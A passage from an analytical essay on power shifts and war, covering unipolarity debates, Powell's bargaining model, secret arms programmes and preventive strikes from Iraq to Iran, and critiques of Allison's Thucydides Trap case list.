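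Most weak states accommodate the dominant power. A few refuse, often because the dominant power is allied with a neighbour they fear. These states have to defend themselves, and the most reliable way to do so is with a nuclear weapon. Once they had one, the dominant power could never again credibly threaten to overthrow them, so it has good reason to stop them from getting it, and war may break out before the weapon is ready.

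The gap between the United States and a country like Iraq was enormous and, by most measures, hardly changing. But a nuclear bomb would quickly have made Iraq a country that the United States could not invade. Some of the wars that Monteiro attributes to unequal power therefore also fit the logic of preventive war, because they were fought over an expected shift in power.

Monteiro supported his theory with a count of wars between states. A "great-power year" is one great power in one year, so two great powers over ten years make 20. The last row below instead gives his count of wars divided by the number of calendar years.

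| | 1816–1945, several great powers | 1946–1989, two | 1990–2011, one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power years | 791 | 88 | 22 |
| Great-power years at war | 143 (18%) | 14 (16%) | 13 (59%) |
| Wars involving a great power | 33 | 3 | 4 |
| Wars per great-power year | 0.042 | 0.034 | 0.182 |
| Wars per calendar year | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.18 |

After 1990, the United States fought four wars, over Kuwait and Kosovo and in Afghanistan and Iraq. These 22 years make up less than a tenth of American history but more than a quarter of the time the country has spent at war.

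The count shows that the United States fought a great deal, but it is poor evidence that the world did. Dividing by the number of great powers makes the era before 1945 look calmer than it was, because there were about six at a time. Per calendar year, great powers entered new wars more often before 1945 than after 1990. It is fairer to compare the United States during the Cold War with the United States afterward. It was at war for about 30% of the Cold War and 59% of the next two decades, assuming that 13 of the 14 Cold War years at war were American years in Korea and Vietnam and the other was the Soviet invasion of Hungary.

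Even that increase depends on two wars. Afghanistan accounts for 11 of the 13 years, and the Iraq war of 2003 to 2010 falls inside the same period. Without them, the figure would be two years in 22, or 9%. Wohlforth (2012) made much the same criticism in a review, calling Monteiro's measure "a very convoluted way to say 'Iraq and Afghanistan'." He added that both wars soon became campaigns against insurgents on behalf of recognised governments, and that these campaigns caused well over 90% of the casualties and costs of all American wars since 1990. A theory about how states respond to unequal power explains little about insurgents. It also does not easily explain the invasion of Afghanistan, which followed a terrorist attack on the United States.

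Wohlforth called the years after 1990 the most peaceful since the modern state system emerged in the seventeenth century, based on broader measures such as the number of wars and a person's chance of dying in one. He was writing before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but he had the stronger argument on this point for the two decades that he and Monteiro were debating.

Monteiro's explanation may still be right about which states get attacked. All four wars were against governments without nuclear weapons or a powerful protector. He also wrote in 2011 that the United States would oppose Iran's nuclear programme by force if necessary, and in June 2025 it bombed Iranian nuclear sites. The Kargil conflict of 1999 is weaker evidence. He says his theory would have predicted it because the United States was busy in Kosovo, but he acknowledges in a footnote that Pakistan had begun planning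 the operation years earlier.

Monteiro and Wohlforth also disagree about whether such wars are avoidable. Monteiro expected them to continue for as long as American predominance did. Wohlforth thought unipolarity makes them possible but not inevitable. He pointed out that the United States turned to proxies and covert operations after Korea and Vietnam, even though it was still one of two superpowers. He also doubted that weak states are safer when they can find a great-power ally, because great powers' promises of protection are often unreliable and alliances can spread or prolong a war.

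### When power and benefits match

Both men treat the distribution of power as the main condition for peace or war. In Powell's 1996 bargaining model, which he returned to in his 1999 book *In the Shadow of Power*, the risk of war depends instead on how much the distribution of power differs from the distribution of benefits.

Two states, A and B, share a territory worth 100. Each knows the odds of winning a war but does not know how much a war would cost the other. In Powell's worked case, each side's cost could be anything from 0 to 100 with equal likelihood. Let g be the difference between A's share of the power, meaning its chance of winning, and its share of the territory. The probability of war is then

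g − g²

until g reaches one half, after which it stays at 25%.

Suppose state A has 30% of the power and 30% of the territory, and state B has the rest. A war would on average leave each side with what it already has, minus the losses from fighting, so neither can credibly threaten to attack, and the probability of war is zero.

Now suppose A still has 30% of the power but holds 60% of the territory. B has 70% of the power and only 40% of the territory, so the stronger state is the dissatisfied one. If A concedes nothing, B will attack whenever war would cost it less than 30, and the chance of that is 30%. A can lower the risk by giving up land. But it can't tell whether B would really have fought, so it may be paying for nothing. How much A offers depends on how much it would suffer in a war:

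| Cost of war to A | B's share under A's best offer | Chance that B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 40 or less | 40 (no concession) | 30% |
| 60 | 50 | 20% |
| 80 | 60 | 10% |
| 100 | 70 | 0% |

There is a 40% chance that A's cost is below 40, in which case the risk is 30%. Otherwise the risk is between zero and 30% and averages 15%. The overall probability of war is 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.21, which matches the formula's result for g = 0.3.

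The same 21% applies to two equally strong states if one holds 80% of the territory, and to a state with 90% of the power that holds only 60% of the territory. The nonzero percentages depend on the assumed range of costs, but the zero holds whatever that range is, for any states that dislike gambling or are indifferent to it.

Powell suggested that this is one reason why statistical studies of power and war contradict one another. They record how strong each state is but usually not what share of the benefits it has. A study of pairs whose shares matched their strength would find that unequal power is safe, while a study of other pairs could find the opposite. Nobody has a good measure of benefits, however. Territory can be counted, but influence and prestige can't, and Powell did not offer a way to measure how satisfied a government is with what it has.

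Power is fixed in this model, so it describes stable inequality. If the gap in power is steady, the two sides need to divide the benefits to match it only once. A shifting gap, as in Gilpin's account, repeatedly creates new mismatches between power and benefits, and each one means another round of bargaining with some risk of war. This seems the best argument that a wide and steady gap is safer than a changing one.

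Powell's reasoning also suggests that Moscow's willingness to accept losses may have mattered to the peace of the 1990s as much as American strength did. Moscow lost power very quickly and gave up benefits nearly as quickly. It let its allies in Eastern Europe go in 1989, and ten years later NATO admitted Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic.

### Peace kept by giving way

In Powell's model, war never happens if both sides know each other's costs, because the satisfied state offers just enough to prevent an attack, which Powell calls appeasement. Suppose A again holds 60% of the territory with 30% of the power, and everyone knows that a war would cost B only 5. B can expect 65 from fighting (70 minus the cost of 5), so A has to let it have 65, and A's own share falls from 60 to 35. A data set on war would still count this as a year of peace, despite A's loss.

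A long peace under a dominant power may therefore be poor evidence of how secure the weaker states are. Monteiro notes that a state gives up some freedom in foreign policy when it accommodates the dominant power. A nuclear-armed state can accept this loss because its survival is not in question, but a weak state has to rely on the goodwill of the strong, now and later. Waltz thought that even a moderate dominant power will worry weaker states, because no serious threat obliges it to stay moderate.

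Libya shows what can go wrong when a weaker state disarms. In December 2003 Muammar Gaddafi agreed to give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, and relations with the United States improved. In 2011 a NATO air campaign helped Libyan rebels overthrow him. Libya had been far from building a working bomb, so keeping the programme might not have saved him. North Korea's government nonetheless publicly cited Libya as a reason not to disarm. It had already told American officials in 2003, two weeks after Baghdad fell, that it possessed nuclear weapons.

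A steady gap does not solve this problem, because the strong state will be just as able to break its promises in ten years as it is now. The weaker state can accept that risk or try to narrow the gap.

### Why American dominance lasted

Scholars still dispute whether the system is unipolar. Lind (2024) cites writers on both sides, among them Brooks and Wohlforth, who in 2023 called multipolarity a myth. A reply to them published by the Cato Institute argues that the United States would not need to recruit India and Japan to help against China if it had no rival. It also notes that American officials say the country can no longer meet its commitments in Asia, Europe and the Middle East at the same time.

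Even if unipolarity has ended, it lasted much longer than Waltz expected. One explanation is that the American lead was so large that opposition looked hopeless. This explains well why no great coalition formed against the United States, but less well why the great powers stayed at peace, because the economic gap was not stable. At market exchange rates, China's GDP rose from about 6% of America's in 1991 to about 65% today, and the two countries stayed at peace while most of the gap closed.

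Nuclear weapons are another possible explanation. The publisher's summary of *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (Monteiro 2014) describes American preponderance as potentially durable "in our nuclear world" but likely to bring frequent conflict. States with second-strike capability have less reason to try to match the dominant power. This explanation also fits the years before 1991, when the superpowers avoided war although neither was predominant. It can't explain why Japan and Germany, which have no nuclear weapons of their own, did not rebuild their forces to become independent great powers.

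For those two countries, American policy is a better explanation. The political scientist John Ikenberry credits the peace to the institutions through which the United States leads, which other states widely accept. Monteiro objects that these institutions date from the start of the Cold War, so they are not a result of unipolarity. That is true, but they could still explain why America's allies stayed allies after the Soviet threat ended. In 2002, Charles Kupchan added that two oceans make American power less alarming to Europe and Asia, and that most governments there saw the United States as fairly benign.

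The United States was selective in its restraint, invading Iraq in 2003, and its engagement mattered at least as much. Wohlforth warned in 1999 that the main threat to the system was American withdrawal. In his 2012 review he conceded that a large lead in power doesn't fully explain why the other major powers fought so little, and that the American decision to keep protecting key regions must be part of the explanation. Monteiro expected withdrawal to bring wars among the states left behind, though the United States has never withdrawn on a global scale. In his 2014 book he also argues that lasting predominance depends on letting China's economy grow.

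Kupchan thought this commitment would fade because satisfied powers take on demanding duties abroad when they feel threatened, and a state without a rival feels less threatened. He was wrong to expect the European Union to become a competing centre of power, and he underestimated how long American troops would stay in Europe and Asia. But if he was right about the motive, a very large lead, even a stable one, gradually weakens the leader's willingness to do what helps keep the peace.

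## Hidden arms programmes and misjudged trends, 1904 to 2026

The models of preventive war described so far mostly assume that both sides know their current and future odds of winning, but governments rarely know either. They hide their own weapons, guess at their rivals' and rely on forecasts that often turn out wrong. Two states can fight even when the capability gap between them isn't changing, if they disagree about how large it is.

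### When both sides expect to win

Suppose states A and B dispute a prize worth 100, and war would do each of them damage worth 10. A puts its chance of winning at 70%, and B puts its own at 60%. The two estimates can't both be right, but each state bargains on its own estimate. A expects 70 − 10 = 60 from fighting and B expects 60 − 10 = 50, and each will refuse a settlement worth less than that. Together they want at least 110, so no division of the 100 will satisfy both.

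In general, no division satisfies both sides if

p + r − 1 > a + b

where p and r are the chances of winning that A and B each give themselves, and a and b are their costs of war as shares of the prize. Here the left side is 0.30 and the right side 0.20. If war cost each side 20, the right side would be 0.40 and they could settle despite the same disagreement. Mutual optimism is therefore less dangerous when both sides expect a war to be very destructive.

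Blainey blamed such optimism on national moods. Fearon objects that this explains war by irrationality, and asks how sensible leaders could disagree. Leaders might read the same facts differently because war is complicated, but fully rational ones would disagree only if each knew something the other did not. Even then, each should take the other's confidence as a warning. If they pooled what they knew and agreed that A's chance was 55%, any division that gave A between 45 and 65 would suit both.

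A state cannot convince a rival of its strength just by stating it, because a weak state would gain by making the same claim and the rival knows this. On 21 July 1914 Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. Germany's foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, had already written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". The Russian warning was sincere, but a bluffing government would have said the same thing. Mobilising troops can make a state's words more believable, but largely because it raises the risk of war.

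A state may have good reason to hide its strength even when it could prove it. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, so they made no real concessions over Korea and Manchuria. Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance of winning if it attacked immediately. Fearon traces much of the disagreement to Japan's far better intelligence service, which had found the weak points in Russia's position. To change the Tsar's mind, Japan would have had to point out those weaknesses, and Russia could then have corrected them. Japan instead attacked the Russian fleet at Port Arthur without warning and won the war.

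### Arming in secret

In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) apply this reasoning to power shifts and argue that most large and rapid shifts come from military investment, which a government chooses, rather than from economic growth. The difference matters because a threat of attack can persuade a government to give up a weapons programme, but no government would shut its factories to reassure a rival.

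An example with invented numbers illustrates their argument. A new weapon would gain a state 100 at its rival's expense, and the programme costs 10. The rival can end the programme by attacking, in which case the state loses 60 and the rival loses 20.

If the rival can see everything, the state won't arm, because it would pay for the programme, be attacked and gain nothing. The rival then has no reason to attack, so the threat of preventive war keeps the peace.

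Now suppose inspectors find a secret programme with probability s, and the rival attacks only if they find one. On average, arming gains the state

100(1 − s) − 60s − 10

which is positive if s is below about 0.56. Inspections therefore don't have to be perfect to keep the peace. In this example it is enough for them to catch a cheat slightly more than half the time.

If the chance of detection is lower, say 30%, a state is tempted to arm in secret. Its rival knows this, so an inspection that finds nothing only partly reassures it. The rival will attack without proof if it thinks the chance of a hidden programme is above 20%, since it would lose 100 if the state got the weapon and loses 20 by attacking.

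Neither side can then settle on a fixed policy. If the state always armed, the rival would always attack and the programme would be wasted, but if it never armed, the rival would never attack and the state could arm safely. In the only stable outcome, both sides act unpredictably, and the state arms just often enough to keep the rival suspicious enough to be willing to attack. The table shows this outcome for three different costs of attacking.

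| Cost of the attack to the rival | Suspicion needed to attack | How often the state arms | Attacks without proof that hit a state that is not arming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 59% | 50% |
| 20 | 20% | 26% | 80% |
| 5 | 5% | 7% | 95% |

A rival that can attack effectively and at little loss to itself deters more arming, but it also makes more mistakes, because it needs less evidence before attacking. After an inspection finds nothing, the rival attacks equally often in all three rows, so both the number of mistaken attacks and their share of all attacks rise. Debs and Monteiro reach the same conclusion and use it to explain why powerful states sometimes attack much weaker ones on ambiguous evidence.

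The rival's worry about the future here is a commitment problem. But war also requires that the rival not know whether the state is arming, and the obvious way for an innocent state to settle that is to let inspectors look everywhere. The argument is convincing only where an innocent state has some reason to refuse inspections or cannot prove that it has nothing to hide.

### Iraq in 2003

Debs and Monteiro illustrate their theory with the American-led invasion of Iraq. After the 1991 war, inspectors uncovered a large nuclear weapons programme that foreign intelligence agencies had mostly missed. The inspectors left in December 1998 and did not return until November 2002, so American analysts had little direct evidence in between. In October 2002 most American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would probably have a bomb within the decade, though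 the State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed.

After the invasion, an American-led team of investigators concluded that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991. Saddam Hussein had needed to convince the United States that he had disarmed, but he also wanted Iran to believe he might still have chemical or biological weapons.

American officials also argued publicly for acting without proof. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, said in September 2002, "we don't want the smoking gun to be a mushroom cloud." That position is reasonable if war is cheap. The White House budget director estimated that year that a war might cost $50 to $60 billion, but it cost more than ten times as much. In the example above, an attacker that expects to lose 20 by fighting needs to be only 20% sure, but it should be 80% sure if it will actually lose 80. The low estimate of the war's cost may have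 contributed as much to the decision to attack as the exaggerated estimate of Iraq's weapons.

The theory fits the Iraq war less well in other ways. An inspection that finds nothing should lower suspicion, even if only slightly. Inspectors worked in Iraq for almost four months, and on 7 March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reported no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The invasion began less than two weeks later. American leaders also expressed more than a modest suspicion. Vice President Dick Cheney had said in August 2002 that there was "no doubt" Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Some officials also wanted to overthrow Saddam whatever weapons he had. Uncertainty made the war easier to justify, but better inspections might not have prevented it.

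### Strikes on nuclear programmes

Israel had attacked Iraq's nuclear programme much earlier, on 7 June 1981, when its aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that France was building near Baghdad. Israel knew where the reactor was, because Iraq had bought it openly and accepted IAEA inspections, but could only guess whether Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. After the strike Iraq began a secret effort to enrich uranium, the other main route to a bomb. Inspectors uncovered this programme after 1991, and it was one reason American officials put so little trust in inspections in 2003.

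The Syrian case comes closest to the secret arming that Debs and Monteiro describe. In 2007 Israel obtained photographs from inside a building in the Syrian desert, which showed a nearly finished reactor much like one in North Korea. American intelligence agencies agreed that it was a reactor but had low confidence that it belonged to a weapons programme, because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium. President George W. Bush decided not to bomb it. Israel destroyed it that September. Syria denied that the building was a reactor and did not retaliate. The American and Israeli governments had much the same facts, but Israel, which was closer and more vulnerable, needed less proof to attack.

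When Israel and the United States attacked Iran in June 2025, they knew a great deal about its enriched uranium but much less about whether it intended to build a bomb. IAEA inspectors had regularly measured the stock until that month. The agency last estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of the uranium closest to weapons grade, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. American intelligence agencies had said publicly in March that Iran was not building a weapon. Israel argued that Iran was close to doing so and began bombing on 13 June, and the United States joined nine days later.

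The strikes left outsiders knowing less about Iran's nuclear programme. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed* (2026) reports that they destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, but that Iran has not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium. The 440.9-kilogram figure dates from the day the bombing began, and the IAEA cannot establish how much there is now or where it is, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). The day before the attack, Iran had declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. The agency planned to inspect it on 13 June but has never seen it. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether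 it held nuclear material.

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, and nuclear facilities were among the targets, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. In June the United States and Iran reached an initial deal to end the war. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) reports that the deal called for Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium. The IAEA's head indicated that inspectors would visit the enrichment sites, but they had still not returned to the bombed sites by late November.

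The fighting did not entirely stop. Benari (2026), in *US maintains talks with Iran despite wave of retaliatory strikes*, describes American attacks in July during talks on the nuclear programme. In September another site, at Pickaxe Mountain, caused new alarm. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) says President Trump had repeatedly threatened to strike it. By November the two governments were negotiating quietly, and Salem (2026), in *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*, thought Trump was giving his clearest sign yet that diplomacy might avert another major round of fighting.

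Bombing has clearly set back Iran's known plants, but it has also made outsiders less likely to detect a secret programme. In the example, a lower chance of detection makes arming more tempting and makes an inspection less reassuring when it finds nothing. A strike can therefore create some of the uncertainty that leads to the next strike. This doesn't show that Iran has decided to build a bomb, and outsiders would find it hard to tell if it had.

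In 1994 the United States had good evidence that North Korea was producing plutonium, and considered bombing its reactor complex. It held back largely because North Korean artillery could have devastated Seoul. The evidence was better than the evidence against Iraq in 2003, but the expected consequences of attacking were far worse. This fits the argument that the consequences of an attack matter as much as the strength of the evidence.

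### Which errors are dangerous

A government can also go wrong about a rival's future strength when nobody is hiding anything. In the earlier model of preventive war, a declining state attacks if

δp₂ − p₁ > d / (1 − d)

Suppose the rising state's true chance of winning is 0.30 now (p₁) and 0.50 later (p₂), with δ at 0.9 and the damage from war, d, at 0.2. The declining state should then keep the peace. Each other row in the table changes one of the declining state's beliefs.

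| What the declining state believes | Left side | Right side | Does it attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 0.15 | 0.25 | No |
| Rival's later chance of winning is 0.65 | 0.285 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Rival's present chance of winning is 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.25 | Yes |
| War would destroy only a tenth of benefits | 0.15 | 0.11 | Yes |
| Rival's later chance of winning is 0.35 | 0.015 | 0.25 | No |
| Rival's present chance of winning is 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.25 | No |

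Overestimating a rival's current strength can thus make war less likely, while overestimating its future strength can make war more likely. The risk is greatest when a state is too confident about the current balance of power and too pessimistic about how it will change.

### German fears of Russia before 1914

Germany's leaders came close to that combination in 1914. Russia had looked weak after Japan defeated it in 1905, but it recovered quickly. French loans were paying for railways that would bring Russian troops to the German border faster, which threatened Germany's plan to defeat France before Russia was ready. A new Russian programme would add nearly half a million men to the peacetime army by 1917. In the spring of 1914 Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, told Jagow that Russia would complete its preparations in two or three years and that Germany should fight before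 then. In July Bethmann Hollweg spoke of a Russia that "grows and grows".

Russia's military programme was real, but German leaders probably exaggerated what it would achieve. Russia's total output was growing only slightly faster than Germany's, and its output per person was much lower. Its army ran short of rifles and shells within a year of going to war. In 1917, the year German planners had feared, the Russian state collapsed. The war did much to cause the collapse, and a Russia at peace might have gone on growing, so the collapse doesn't prove the forecast wrong. But German planners paid too little attention to the possibility that Russia, which had gone through a revolution in 1905, might have another.

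The errors about the present were clearer. The German plan assumed that France would fall in about six weeks, but France held out. Russia also moved faster than expected and invaded East Prussia in August 1914. If German leaders had been as doubtful about a quick victory as they were about their prospects in 1917, they would have had much less reason to fight.

### The missile gap

American fears of Soviet missiles in the late 1950s led to an arms race but not to war. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In 1958 American intelligence judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960. By September 1961 American intelligence, using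 satellite photographs, had lowered its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the true number was about four.

This mistake made the Soviet Union look stronger both in the present and in the future, so its effects partly cancelled out. Americans who believed in the missile gap had reason to fear waiting, but also to expect terrible retaliation if they attacked. The United States mostly responded by building more missiles. Khrushchev's bluff may also have encouraged him to threaten the Western position in Berlin from 1958, which was dangerous in itself.

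Correcting the mistake carried its own risk. In October 1961 a senior Pentagon official announced that the United States was well ahead. Khrushchev could no longer bluff, and the next year he secretly sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, where they could reach American cities. Historians disagree about how much he wanted to close the gap and how much to protect Cuba. Either way, he was trying to present the United States with a finished deployment, much as in Debs and Monteiro's argument. An American spy plane photographed the sites before all the missiles were ready, and Kennedy's advisers seriously considered an air strike before he chose a blockade.

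### When will China overtake America?

Forecasts of when China's economy will pass America's at market exchange rates have varied by about two decades. In 2003 Goldman Sachs expected it around 2040, and a few years later brought the date forward to 2027. In 2010 *The Economist* suggested 2019. After the pandemic began, the London consultancy CEBR predicted 2028, but two years later it moved the date to 2036. China's GDP reached about three-quarters of America's in 2021 and has since fallen to about 65%, partly because the yuan weakened and Chinese prices rose much less than American ones.

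Small differences in growth explain most of the swings. Suppose American GDP grows by 4% a year, measured in dollars and including inflation. China's GDP, starting at 65% of America's, would catch up in about 15 years if it grew by 7% a year on the same measure, 23 years at 6%, and 45 years at 5%. Nobody can forecast growth over decades to within a percentage point, and none of these figures allows for what AI might do to either economy.

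The forecasts that set too early a date for China to overtake the United States probably gave Americans more reason to fear decline. They may also have strengthened support for tariffs and limits on technology exports, though the United States did not respond with force. But they also gave China a reason to be patient.

Later dates for China catching up reverse those incentives. American leaders have less reason to hurry if China may never catch up, but Chinese leaders who concluded that their country had already peaked might decide that waiting no longer helped them. Underestimating China's prospects could be more dangerous than the old overestimates, especially if Chinese leaders also believed that a war would be short.

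## The Thucydides Trap and its critics, 2012 to 2026

Many people know the danger of power transitions as the "Thucydides Trap", a phrase from Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist and former US assistant secretary of defense. He first set out the idea in the Financial Times in August 2012, according to China Heritage's *Watching China Watching*, and developed it in a 2015 magazine article and a 2017 book, *Destined for War*. His best-known finding is that rising powers have threatened to displace ruling ones 16 times in the past 500 years, and that 12 of those rivalries ended in war.

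### Athens, Sparta and fear

Thucydides, an Athenian general who lived through the war between Athens and Sparta, distinguished each side's public complaints from what he thought was the truest cause. In the translation that Allison uses, Athens's rise and the fear it caused in Sparta "made war inevitable". Other translators write that these "forced" or "compelled" the war, which is closer to the Greek.

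Athens grew strong after 478 BCE by leading an alliance against Persia and turning it into a tribute-paying empire. It fought Sparta, and in 446 BCE the two agreed to a thirty-year peace. In 433 BCE Corcyra, which was at war with Sparta's ally Corinth, asked Athens for an alliance. Corcyra had the largest navy in Greece after Athens's, and Athens agreed. More quarrels followed, and Corinth urged Sparta to fight, hinting that it might otherwise look for another protector. The Spartan king Archidamus advised delay, but the assembly voted for war. Thucydides writes that the allies' arguments influenced the vote less than Spartan fear "of the further growth" of Athens, in the translation quoted in The Strategy Bridge's *Destined for Competition*.

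Some classicists think Thucydides' own narrative contradicts him. The historian Arthur Waldron cites two of them, Donald Kagan and Ernst Badian, in *There is no Thucydides Trap* (2017), his hostile review of Allison's book for the Foreign Policy Research Institute. Kagan argued that Athenian power had stopped growing well before the war. Athens lost a large expedition in Egypt in the 450s, had given up most of its gains on the Greek mainland by 446 BCE, and expanded little over the next decade. In The China Project's version of the review, Waldron also argues that the Athenians forced the war on Sparta. That is hard to reconcile with the Spartan vote, although Athens could probably have avoided war by lifting its trade ban on Megara, another Spartan ally.

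Kagan's point is a good argument against steady Athenian growth, but an alliance can shift power faster than economic growth can. In 433 BCE Sparta saw the two largest Greek navies join forces. This sudden, visible shift fits the theory of preventive war better than it fits a claim about decades of growth. In *Why Thucydides' Trap Misinforms Sino-American Relations*, Chan asks whether Athens rose by conquest or by domestic growth, which matters because Organski's theory concerns domestic growth.

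Allison concedes part of the criticism in an interview, Allison and Stewart (2017), *Graham Allison on "Destined for War"*. He calls "inevitable" an exaggeration and thinks Thucydides meant only that the odds of avoiding war were poor. He also gives Sparta's fear as much weight as Athens's growth. That helps answer Kagan's objection, since Spartans could fear an Athens that was no longer growing, but it means each modern case needs evidence of fear as well as of a rise.

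### How Allison's team chose the cases

The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, from Allison's research centre at Harvard, lists these rivalries:

| Period | Ruling power | Rising power | War? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 15th century | Portugal | Spain | No |
| Early 16th century | France | Hapsburgs | Yes |
| 16th and 17th centuries | Hapsburgs | Ottoman Empire | Yes |
| Early 17th century | Hapsburgs | Sweden | Yes |
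| Mid-to-late 17th century | Dutch Republic | England | Yes |
| Late 17th to mid-18th century | France | Britain | Yes |
| Late 18th and early 19th centuries | Britain | France | Yes |
| Mid-19th century | France and Britain | Russia | Yes |
| Mid-19th century | France | Germany | Yes |
| Late 19th and early 20th centuries | China and Russia | Japan | Yes |
| Early 20th century | Britain | United States | No |
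| Early 20th century | Britain, with France and Russia | Germany | Yes |
| Mid-20th century | Soviet Union, France and Britain | Germany | Yes |
| Mid-20th century | United States | Japan | Yes |
| 1940s to 1980s | United States | Soviet Union | No |
| 1990s to present | Britain and France | Germany | No |

A ruling power in this list may lead only a region or a single field such as sea trade, so it is not necessarily a dominant power in Organski's sense. The Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology* explains that the team looked for rapid shifts in the balance of power that could let a rival displace the leader. The team took its cases from standard histories and used *The New Cambridge Modern History* to settle disagreements between them. A conflict counts as a war if it killed at least 1,000 people a year.

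The team did not quantify "rapid", and it acknowledges that scholars have no agreed measure of national power. Some of the cases are also very long, such as the wars between the Hapsburgs and the Ottomans from 1526 to 1699. A long enough case will probably contain a war whether or not either state is rising. Two states with a 1% chance of going to war each year would have an 18% chance of at least one war in 20 years, but an 82% chance in 173 years.

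The team also codes motives inconsistently. Portugal fought in Castile's war of succession in the 1470s, but the team leaves that war out of the Portuguese-Spanish case because it thinks Portugal wanted to inherit Castile, not stop its rise. Yet it counts the War of the Spanish Succession, also fought over who would inherit a throne, in the case of France and Britain.

### What Allison thinks the figure predicts

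In a comment reprinted in the Belfer Center's *Press Reviews and Praise*, Henry Kissinger hoped that the United States and China would become the fifth peaceful case and not the thirteenth war. This treats the rivalry as another case from the same set, with a 75% chance of war. Allison has sometimes encouraged that reading. In 2015 he wrote that, judging by the historical record, war was "more likely than not".

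At other times Allison claims much less. In his book, he agrees with the objection that 16 cases are too few to support general laws, replying that he did not set out to "create a data set for statisticians". Hanania quotes this reply in *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics* and finds it inconsistent with basing policy advice on the same cases. He is right that a number doesn't become more reliable because its author isn't a statistician. Even if the 16 cases were independent random draws, a standard 95% confidence interval for the rate of war would run from about 48% to 93%.

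Allison answered "yes and no" when asked in the 2017 interview whether the two countries were destined for war. He expects war if governments carry on as usual, but thinks they can avoid it by making concessions on matters that are not vital to them. He also names nuclear weapons, the close ties between the two economies and a shared interest in limiting climate change as factors that favour peace.

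### Changing the list

Critics dispute individual cases, and their objections could raise or lower the rate of war. DiCicco, Chong and colleagues (2020), in *Roundtable XII-2*, discuss many of these disputes in reviews of a book by Steve Chan. Chan considers the Anglo-American transition the only clear one in history, which would make the rate of war zero out of one. In his review, Levy counts at least two more: England replacing the Netherlands as the leading naval and commercial power, and France replacing Spain as the leading power on the continent. Allison's list does not include the transition from Spain to France as a separate case, although the two countries fought from 1635 to 1659.

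Two of the wars look especially doubtful as examples of the trap. By the Belfer Center's own account, the Crimean War showed that Russia was much weaker than it had seemed, and Japan in 1941 was far too small to displace the United States. A sceptic could also drop the Swedish case, because Sweden joined a war over religion and imperial authority that had begun twelve years earlier, and the Ottoman case, because of its length. As for peaceful transitions, Hanania points out that China passed both Japan and Russia in GDP without a war. Anyone who thinks the Soviet Union and reunified Germany never came close to displacing another power would drop those two peaceful cases.

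| List of cases | Wars | Cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allison's list | 12 | 16 | 75% |
| Without Crimea and US–Japan | 10 | 14 | 71% |
| Also without the Swedish and Ottoman cases | 8 | 12 | 67% |
| Those four out, China passing Japan and Russia in | 8 | 14 | 57% |
| Allison's list plus China passing Japan and Russia | 12 | 18 | 67% |
| Allison's list plus France passing Spain | 13 | 17 | 76% |
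| Without the two peaceful cases since 1945 | 12 | 14 | 86% |

Adding eight peaceful cases, or removing eight of the twelve wars, would lower the rate of war to 50%. Allison has replied to critics of the list that his team followed leading historians and tried to include every case since 1500. The team has invited suggestions and is considering additions, including regional rivalries and rivalries between lesser powers.

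Levy objects more to mixing regional and global contests. The case file gives each rivalry a "domain", which for seven of them includes something global, such as overseas empire or sea power. Four of those seven rivalries (57%) ended in war, compared with eight of the other nine (89%). The prediction for the United States and China therefore depends on whether they are competing for Asia or for the world, and they may be doing both. With so few cases, the difference could easily be chance.

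Allison treats the First World War mainly as a contest between Britain and a rising Germany. Levy replies that the Anglo-German naval race was largely over by 1912 and that German leaders were more worried about the rise of Russia. The Belfer Center accepts that there was a second trap between Germany and Russia, though Levy thinks Allison's pages on it read like a late addition to the book. The case counts as a war on either reading, so the share of rivalries that ended in war stays the same. But the lesson changes, because Germany was the declining power in its rivalry with Russia, as in Copeland's account.

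### The missing comparison

The case list includes only pairs of great powers in which at least one was rising. Allison's team argues that the list is free of selection bias because the team sought every such case rather than a sample. But even a complete list of rising powers can't show how often other rivals fought. A rise would add nothing to the danger if similar rivals with no rising power also went to war 75% of the time over equally long periods, but would triple it if they did so 25% of the time.

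Britain and France appear twice in the list, first with Britain rising and then with France rising, and they fought in both periods. They also fought from 1778 to 1783, between the two cases. Perhaps they were persistent rivals regardless of which was rising.

Houweling and Siccama compared pairs of major powers in which one overtook the other with pairs in which neither did. The pairs with an overtaking were about twice as likely to fight, which is a more modest claim than a 75% chance of war.

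### How the trap differs from power transition theory

DiCicco and colleagues discuss whether Allison has merely renamed an older theory. Tadeusz Kugler, one of the reviewers, thinks Allison's book can look like a popular rewriting of *The War Ledger* that leaves out its definitions, its measurements and most of the research that followed. Allison's team lists Gilpin and Levy, but not Organski, among the authors it started from.

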